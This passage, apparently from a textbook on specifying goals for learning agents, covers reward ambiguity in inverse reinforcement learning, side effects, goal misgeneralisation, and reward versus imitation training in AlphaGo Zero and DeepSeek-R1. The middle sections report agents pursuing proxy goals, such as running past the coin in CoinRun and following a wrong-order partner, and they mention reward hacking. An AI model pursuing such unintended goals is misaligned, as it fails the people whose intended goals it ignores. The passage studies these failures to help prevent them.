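### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell's inequalities allow a reward of zero everywhere, which a learner can discard as useless. Rewards that fit the behaviour and look informative cause more trouble. One way to produce them is *potential-based shaping*. Take any reward $r$, choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, and set

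$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

The new reward adds a bonus when the agent enters a state with high $\Phi$ and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a whole run these terms cancel, except for $\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. All policies therefore rank in the same order under both rewards.

In a simplified mountain-car task, suppose the tutor wants to be at the summit, where each step is worth 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $\Phi$ be 10 on the left-hand slope and 0 elsewhere.

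| State and action | Result | $r$ | $r'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley, reverse | Left-hand slope | 0 | 9 |
| Valley, forward | Stays in the valley | 0 | 0 |
| Left-hand slope, forward | Summit | 0 | −10 |
| Summit, stay | Summit | 1 | 1 |

Reversing first and then parking at the summit earns 8.1 in total under either reward. If the car gets a stronger engine, driving forward takes it straight to the summit. If the left-hand slope also ices over, reversing only spins the wheels. With both changes, driving forward is worth 9 under $r$ and spinning the wheels is worth nothing. Under the values stored for $r'$, driving forward is still worth 9, but spinning the wheels earns 9 at every step, or 90 in total. An agent that inferred $r'$ would therefore stay in the valley, spinning its wheels.

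A learner that considers only rewards attached to states would never infer this $r'$, because $r'$ gives the two actions in the valley different rewards. It also couldn't represent a tutor who cares about fuel.

The same ambiguity remains when the learner assumes a maximum-entropy tutor, who chooses better actions more often but not always. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that behaviour alone identifies such a tutor's reward only up to a shaping term. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a policy $\pi$:

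$$r_t(s,a) = \ln \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

Here $\nu_t(s)$ is the value of state $s$ at time $t$, which the learner can choose freely except that it must be zero at the end. Each choice gives exactly one reward under which the tutor's policy is optimal and the states have those values. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is undetermined for events that the tutor's policy never produces, so a tutor who never meets ice gives no evidence about what to do on it.

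Demonstrations in varied environments reduce this ambiguity. Watching the tutor drive the stronger car straight to the summit in icy weather would have let the learner reject $r'$. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will transfer to new conditions if the demonstrations come from environments with linearly independent transition matrices, which roughly means that actions have sufficiently different effects in each environment. The learner may still not know the exact reward, but the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect what it should do.

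More recordings of the same behaviour can't replace this variety. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a learner that tries to infer the follower's reward in a game between a leader and a follower. If both players keep to one fixed pair of policies, the learner sometimes can't recover the exact reward. The paper therefore sets an easier target, a reward that predicts roughly the same responses to the leader, but shows that observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to learn even that.

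### Separating goals from errors

All these results assume that the tutor acts well, or errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write the tutor's policy as $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is the tutor's reward and $p$ is a *planner* that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the tutor's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

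Any reward is then compatible with the behaviour, because for every reward, some planner produces $\pi$. Here are five explanations of a tutor who drives to the summit and parks.

| What the tutor wants | How the tutor chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Drives this way regardless of reward |
| To take exactly the actions the tutor takes | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly those actions | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
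| To be at the summit | Plans well |
| To be anywhere except the summit | Plans well for the opposite of the goal |

Watching the tutor on more hills doesn't show which explanation is right, because each one fits what the tutor does on every hill. A tutor who wants to avoid summits but always plans to get the opposite of what they want will park on every summit, just like a tutor who wants to reach summits and plans well.

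Choosing the simplest explanation does little to resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour, a few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy $\pi$, and a few more can turn $\pi$ into any of the first three explanations in the table. Those explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one possible. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a little code, so wanting to avoid the summit is about as simple an explanation as wanting to reach it.

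Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of each human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. The rest of their argument depends on using a programming language in which the basic operations are short, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

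The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable explanation were the shortest of all, its opposite would be nearly as short. A learner that pursues a reward only because it fits can't rule out choosing the wrong explanation and incurring a loss at least half as large as the worst any policy could cause.

In practice, weak assumptions exclude the absurd explanations. Almost everyone would agree that people usually act for their goals instead of against them, and that they sometimes make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and point out that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about one another's goals, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

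It is harder to decide how much of a person's behaviour is a mistake. Someone who buys cigarettes every day but wants to stop makes the same purchases as someone who is happy to smoke. A learner that assumes people make occasional random errors will conclude that both want to smoke, while one that assumes people give too much weight to immediate pleasure may conclude that both want to stop.

### Declaring how good the tutors are

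A person can also tell the learner how large the tutor's errors might be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect tutors, each with a declared limit $\epsilon$ on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. The method keeps every reward under which each tutor is within their limit. Adding a tutor either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged.

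For example, suppose the rewards for summit and valley add up to 1, and a tutor's score is their average reward per step. The earlier tutor, who climbs but always wanders back, spends half the time in each place. If that tutor is within 0.2 of the best score, the reward for the summit is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the learner can't tell which place the tutor prefers. A second tutor spends 90 per cent of the time at the summit and is within 0.1 of the best score. This raises the lower limit for the summit's reward to 0.44, which still allows a slight preference for the valley. The learner might need a third tutor to rule that out.

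Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the remaining error is small if some mixture of the tutors' behaviour is close to optimal and the tutors' declared limits are small. Under a stricter condition, the method works without any near-optimal tutor if the differences in the tutors' behaviour expose each seriously wrong reward. They also construct data sets on which this method's error becomes arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the tutors stay wrong by a fixed amount.

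These guarantees hold only if the declared limits are true. If someone declared that the wandering tutor was perfect, the method would infer that the summit and valley were equally good. A constant reward still fits, as it does with Ng and Russell's inequalities, so the method needs another rule to choose a useful reward. The result is a good reason to use tutors who differ, but the method relies on a person's judgement of how much tutors err instead of an assumption about how they err.

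### Asking questions and giving lessons

A tutor may also overlook something that matters to them. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a desk might not notice that the cup passes over a laptop. The recording would look the same if the tutor didn't care about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that identifies features the tutor seems to have neglected and asks for more demonstrations that focus on them.

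The learning algorithm then treats the two sets of demonstrations differently. For each feature, it has a separate rationality parameter that describes how reliably the tutor's behaviour reflects that feature's importance. In the requested demonstrations, it sets this parameter high for the features the robot asked about and low for the others. If the tutor still carries the cup over the laptop after the robot asks about it, that is fairly good evidence that the tutor doesn't mind. This assumes that people pay attention to what the robot asks about.

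A tutor who knows that a robot is learning can also choose actions for what they teach the robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn about the reward and the human a reason to teach the robot.

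In the paper's example, the human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$. A human who ignores what the robot will learn makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the human's own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

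The best human policy is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, though this maximises immediate reward only at exactly 0.5. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that tutors maximise immediate reward, so even a perfectly rational tutor has a reason to violate that assumption.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 500 random rewards. A program played the human, and the robot used maximum-entropy inference. Demonstrations designed to teach led to better robot behaviour than expert demonstrations did. They worked best when the robot expected the tutor to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between rewards with the same best route. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes evidence that inverse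 reinforcement learning can also benefit when people deliberately show a task instead of just doing it.

Cooperation doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the robot still has to assume how the human's actions depend on what the human wants. The optimal solution also requires the human and the robot to agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible in practice. If the robot assumes the human is teaching when the human is only doing the task, it will read two paperclips as a sign that $\theta$ is above 0.55, when it may be 0.52.

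### An unstated preference is not neutral

Designers could avoid these problems of interpretation by writing the preferences themselves. The argument that this makes the goal explicit also has three premises:

- The designer knows what to write.
- The agent treats anything the designer doesn't care about as unimportant.
- The agent pursues what the designer wrote.

The goal-floor-hole example showed how easily a designer can get the numbers wrong. Even a designer who knows exactly what matters may have trouble saying that something else doesn't matter.

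Giving each of two rooms a probability of 0.5, the obvious way to express indifference between them, makes the agent prefer plans that leave its final room uncertain. As with the coin toss described earlier, the risk term is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for a plan that is certain to end in one room and zero for a plan equally likely to end in either.

This can interfere with the goals that do matter. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and then park in one of two rooms. The designer gives delivery a probability of 0.9 and makes the two rooms equally likely whether or not the parcel is delivered.

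| Plan | Chance of delivery | Final room | Risk from delivery | Risk from room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | Always the same | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Careless | 43% | Either, at random | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The agent chooses the careless plan, so it gives up more than half its deliveries to make its parking place unpredictable. Increasing $\beta$ sharpens the preferences and reduces the problem. At $\beta = 2$ the agent prefers the careful plan to this careless one, but it would still choose a plan with random parking that delivers only 68 per cent of the time.

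The penalty grows with the number of unimportant variables. If the designer gives equal preference to both values of ten unrelated yes-or-no facts about a house, a plan that leaves all ten predictable receives a penalty of 6.9 nats, while one that leaves them completely random receives none.

A designer can avoid the penalty by leaving the room out of the risk calculation. The agent then compares only its predictions about the parcel with its preferences, and both rooms are equally good. The designer has to realise that a uniform preference isn't the same as no preference, and to know which variables to leave out.

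### Side effects

A reward function expresses indifference more easily. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 for everything else, where it parks doesn't affect its reward. But the robot also has no reason to protect anything the designer forgot to mention. Suppose a vase stands on the shortest route, which takes 9 steps, and going around the vase takes 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delivery is worth 0.914 by the short route and 0.904 by the long one, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase.

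Researchers call such damage a *side effect*. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a house contains too many other things to list. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes *relative reachability*, a method that instead penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. After the vase breaks, the agent can't reach any state with an intact vase, so it is penalised even though the designer specified no penalty for breaking the vase.

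This general rule still depends on the designer's choices. The agent is not penalized for damage that would also have occurred if it had done nothing, so the penalty depends on how the designer defines doing nothing. The paper also suggests giving states different weights, because people care much more about being able to reach some than others. With equal weights, a robot might avoid moving dust as strongly as it avoids breaking a vase. But to set the weights, the designer would have to write down the values that the rule had been hoped to leave out.

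Active inference agents can also cause side effects. If the designer leaves the vase out of the risk calculation, the agent, like the reward maximiser, has no reason to protect it. If the designer makes "broken" and "intact" equally likely in the prior preferences, the agent favours policies that leave the vase's fate uncertain.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A designer can write the right reward and still get an agent that pursues something else. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that agrees with the reward throughout training, then competently pursues that goal in new conditions where the two differ. The agent then scores badly on a correct reward, which distinguishes this failure from reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a faulty one.

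Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

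The agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the wall where the coin had always been. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different goal from the part that chooses actions, and neither goal was to get the coin.

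In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward hadn't specified whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was wrong. The researchers compare this to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where a set of demonstrations can fit several goals. A set of training levels can also fit several goals, and something other than the reward then determines which one the agent learns.

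*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert partner visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. The agent received correct rewards throughout training, but following a reliable tutor was an easier goal to learn than visiting the spheres in the right order.

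Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how agents fill such gaps. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Some had one goal object, and others had one followed by another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

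The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. They were right 89.7 per cent of the time. Each agent had therefore acquired something close to a ranking of 24 objects, although its reward had specified only one or two of them. Shape generally influenced these rankings more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the matching colour, so it is hard to predict from a general rule which feature an agent will treat as its goal.

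Varied training helps, as it does with demonstrations. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels made the agent go for it much more often in tests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also proposes changing the training objective. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place on one level in 100, and an agent that always runs right misses it there. Its average reward is still 9.9 out of 10, so ordinary training does little to correct it. *Minimax regret* instead scores an agent on the level where its reward falls furthest short of the best possible. This agent's regret is 10, the worst possible.

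The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the best policy by that measure. Neither approach can help if the coin is at the end of every possible training level.

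An active inference agent that calculates its risk from an explicit $C$ each time it plans can't replace that $C$ with a different goal. But it can still end up pursuing a different goal if part of the system is a trained neural network. Çatal and colleagues, for example, defined their mountain-car agent's preference over internal states that a network had learned. If a network were trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, it might use the same internal state for "at the coin" and "at the right-hand end". A policy network trained to minimise expected free energy could also learn a shortcut that works only in training, as any trained policy could.

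### Inspecting and correcting a specification

A person who wants to check or change what an agent pursues has different options with each method.

| Method | What a person can inspect | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The recordings, and how the policy behaves in tests | Add or remove recordings and retrain |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The inferred reward and the behaviour it leads to | Add varied demonstrations or change the assumptions about the tutor |
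| Preference distribution with explicit planning | Each preferred outcome and the plans it favours | Change the probabilities and plan again |
| Reward with a trained policy | The written reward, and how the policy behaves in tests | Change the reward or training levels and retrain |

Being able to read a specification is useful only if its numbers mean what they seem to mean. Someone reading $r'$ from the earlier example would think that the tutor enjoyed reversing, and someone reading the parcel robot's preferences would think that the room didn't matter. Calculating how the agent would rank a few plans reveals both mistakes more reliably than reading the numbers, as long as some of the plans are unusual, such as reversing on ice or parking at random.

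Explicit preferences are the easiest to correct, since a planner with a good model can use new ones immediately. The probabilities must add up to 1, however, so a designer who raises one has to decide which others to lower. Correcting a trained policy is slower and may be incomplete. Brown and Young found that what agents valued in their first training goal still influenced their choices after training on a second. Features shared by both goals became more attractive, which inhibited learning about the new ones. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore produce different results from training it on that goal from the start.

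### Combining demonstrations with stated preferences

Demonstrations and stated preferences can fill each other's gaps. A tutor who walks around the vase shows that it matters, even though the designer forgot to mention it. A designer who states that the parcel must arrive can keep the robot from copying the tutor's failed deliveries. Carey's quantilizers and the MYOE agent of Nguyen and colleagues both combine demonstrations with a stated reward.

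The difficulty is deciding which source to trust for each preference. A designer might state a preference for delivery and fill in everything else from the tutor's recordings. Suppose the tutor parked in room A in all 20 recorded runs. If the designer adds one to each room's count so that neither probability is zero, the preferences for A and B are 21/22 and 1/22.

Parking in A now carries almost no penalty, because the 0.69 for being predictable is gone, but parking in B carries a penalty of 3.09. The robot would rather park in A without delivering the parcel, for a penalty of 2.35, than deliver it nine times in ten and park in B. If the tutor parked in A only because it was nearest, the robot has learned a habit as a goal more important than the delivery. The designer could discover this by asking the tutor whether the room matters, or by recording a few runs with room A closed.

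## Go programs and language models trained with and without human examples

Most of the evidence so far comes from small grids, mountain cars and simulated robots. Go programs and language models are far larger, and researchers have trained both with and without human examples. These systems maximise rewards. None has a prior preference distribution or scores its policies by expected free energy, so results from them can't resolve questions about active inference itself. But they help show when an agent with a measure of success can manage without a tutor.

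### From human games to self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs used a neural network that learned to predict human experts' moves, which is behaviour cloning, and then improved through reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner from any position, and a tree search used both networks to choose moves. In March 2016, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

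AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented in 2017, used no human games. Its single network started with random weights. Given a position, the network returned a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of who would win. Before each move in a game against itself, the program ran 1,600 simulations in a tree search guided by the network. The search produced a second set of move probabilities, $\pi_a$, which were usually much better than the network's own. When the game ended, the rules gave a result $z$ of +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

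$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term improves the prediction of the winner, the second moves the network's choices closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

The second term is the behaviour cloning objective with the search as the tutor. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned by imitation, but from a tutor it produced itself by spending more computation on each position. As in DAgger, the tutor advised on positions that the learner had reached. The tutor improved whenever the network did, because the search used the network.

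After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the match conditions used against Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals.

Neither match isolates the effect of the human games. AlphaGo Lee had an older network design, and Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 rating points. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 per cent of games. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it began from human games and had the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-made features that AlphaGo Zero did not.

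In a third, cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on amateur games from an online server, then measured how often its first choice matched a professional's move.

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-play for 3 days, same size | 49.0% |
| Self-play for 40 days, larger | 51.3% |

The human-trained network was the best at predicting human moves, but the self-play program, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Agreement with a tutor is therefore a poor measure of skill once the learner can surpass the tutor, because moves better than the tutor's count as errors. AlphaGo Zero found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred previously unknown variations.

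Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search during play. With search, the version trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185. The same network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, without search. That was slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

### A complete win condition

Go suits training without human examples because its rules fully define success. A program that wins with strange moves has still won. The robot that had to cross a room also had to protect the rug, but a Go program only has to win. Human games could have helped AlphaGo Zero learn how to win, but they contain no further information about the goal.

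The rules of Go also provide an exact simulator, so the program can practise millions of times without wearing out a robot or hurting anyone. Self-play removes the problem of finding a first success, because one player wins even when both choose moves at random. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay difficult but winnable.

People still had to supply information other than demonstrations, including rules in a form a computer could apply. Ordinary human scoring isn't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled who owns which territory, so Silver and colleagues trained the program with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which is stricter. They also gave the program the board's symmetries and a network suited to grids, and tuned the search settings.

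### A language model rewarded for correct answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, without first showing it any worked solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, which put the reasoning before the answer. DeepSeek placed no other conditions on the reasoning.

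For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the program gave each a reward $r_i$. The training algorithm then calculated an *advantage* for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward depends only on correctness and one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would get at least one right answer in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16.

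R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. The competition took place before the cutoff date of the base model's training data, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its filters couldn't catch paraphrased test questions. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1 per cent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of the result.

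As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer answers and more often checked or revised its work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Nobody demonstrated this behavior during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek presents it as the model's own discovery. However, part of the change may have come from DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length at step 8,200. Scores and answer lengths jumped at that point, and the word "wait" became much more common after step 8,000.

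### How much human text had already taught it

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but R1-Zero started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from web pages and e-books. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these included much mathematics and code, with many worked examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The paper says this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

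Without this training, the method would have had nothing to reward. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer once in $10^{50}$ attempts on average. R1-Zero was therefore trained "without examples" in a narrower sense than AlphaGo Zero. It had no solutions to copy during reinforcement learning, but it had already learned from an enormous number of human solutions by predicting text, which is a form of imitation.

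People also supplied the problems and a way to check the answers. DeepSeek's mathematics set had 26,000 questions with known answers and excluded proofs because they are hard to check automatically. *SARL* (2026) describes this reliance on tasks with objective answers and automatic checks as a bottleneck for reinforcement learning. Checking only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess as much as correct reasoning.

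### What examples repaired

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, which its training hadn't covered. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, whose training began with several thousand examples.

R1-Zero generated most of the raw material for these solutions, and a program kept the outputs with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for the product, because users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking aloud. It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

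R1's training had four stages. DeepSeek trained a model called Dev1 on the first examples, then used reinforcement learning to turn it into Dev2. It then used Dev2 to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained Dev3 on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
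| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

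The first examples helped most clearly with following instructions, where Dev1 scored 25 points more than R1-Zero. Dev1 scored lower on mathematics and science, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. DeepSeek trained Dev1 from the base model, before any reinforcement learning, so the lower scores don't show that examples damaged R1-Zero's reasoning. Dev1 scored 59.0 per cent on AIME and the base model 15.6, a large gain from a few thousand examples.

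According to the paper's appendix, DeepSeek also trained Dev3 from the base model, using supervised learning on the 800,000 examples. By imitation alone, Dev3 matched R1-Zero on AIME and followed instructions much better. Reinforcement learning had been necessary to find the solutions, but another model could then learn from them by behaviour cloning.

R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. These two results fit DeepSeek's earlier suspicion that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model discovers. However, the models also differed in their rewards and in how long their answers could be during training, so the table doesn't show that the human examples caused the lower scores.

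Examples didn't stop the mixing of languages either. In DeepSeek's test, a smaller model that had learned from the same first examples gradually began to mix languages again during reinforcement learning. Adding a reward for the proportion of words in the right language prevented this, but made the model slightly worse at coding. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage a model to keep a habit it learned from examples, so DeepSeek had to reward the habit too.

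### Imitation and reward on changed tasks

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training when the rules of a task change, using an 11-billion-parameter model that reads both text and images. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the usual name for behaviour cloning in language models.

In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions included these new values. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It was trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". The table gives the percentage of card problems solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the changed rules.

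| Task | Before either training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised training made the model worse at all four tasks, while reinforcement learning made it better. The gains with cards were small, and the model still failed about 85 per cent of the problems. After supervised training, its score on the text navigation task fell from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, which is the strongest evidence that this training had made it keep applying the old rule.

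The training data alone can't explain this difference, because "a jack is worth 10" and "a jack is worth whatever value the instructions give" fit every training problem equally well, whether the model copies solutions or receives rewards. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, including those in which it reads the rule from the instructions. Copying solutions instead pushes the model towards one set of written solutions, none of which contains an 11.

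Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. After training on New York streets, the reinforcement learner's score on routes in other cities rose from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent, while the supervised learner's fell from 16.7 to 11.1 per cent. These percentages would fit a test of 18 routes, in which case the reinforcement learner gained 11 routes and the supervised learner lost one.

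The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Every supervised example followed one rule, and earlier sections showed that narrow demonstrations leave the goal ambiguous. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap in generalization partly to the data and proposes filtering the examples to narrow it. It also cites work in which small models that copied a stronger model's solutions reasoned better than models trained by reinforcement learning.

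Reinforcement learning also depended on supervised training in these experiments. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers, and the checking program couldn't extract a result to reward. A round of supervised training fixed the format. Too much supervised training was harmful, though, because reinforcement learning couldn't correct a model that had already overfitted to the old rule. DeepSeek's base model didn't need this first step, probably because it was better at following the required format.

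### Can rewards teach a new ability?

Perhaps reinforcement learning only strengthens answers that the base model already gives and never teaches it anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Models trained with automatically checked rewards did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts.

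Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on one problem to 95 per cent but lowers the other to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 47.5 per cent and the base model 5. With 100 attempts, where one success is enough, the base model averages 99.4 per cent and the trained model only 50. The trained model is far more reliable on a single attempt but can solve fewer problems. The paper concludes that the base model limits what such training can achieve, and finds that training a model to copy a stronger model's solutions can take it beyond this limit.

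*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into complex ones that the base model lacks. For example, if a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising its success rate on each step to 90 per cent raises its success rate on the whole task to 35 per cent. The model can practise the steps on easier problems, where it often receives a reward, and then use them in combinations it had almost never completed before.

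Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the comparison allows. The base model in this example would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of completing the task. With unlimited attempts, even a player who moves at random will eventually play a perfect game of Go, but AlphaGo Zero still learned something new. The finding about pass@k is therefore most informative when $k$ is small enough that someone could run and check that many attempts.

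Both sides agree that a standard reinforcement learner can't learn from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A demonstration would also supply the first success. A curriculum requires less information about the solution than a demonstration does, but a person or program still has to find problems of the right difficulty.

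### Goals written as principles

For tasks whose results no program can check, such as giving tactful advice, developers can write down principles and have a language model apply them. Anthropic, an AI company, introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers provocative requests, criticises its answers against a written principle, rewrites them and learns from the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful. These judgements train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning.

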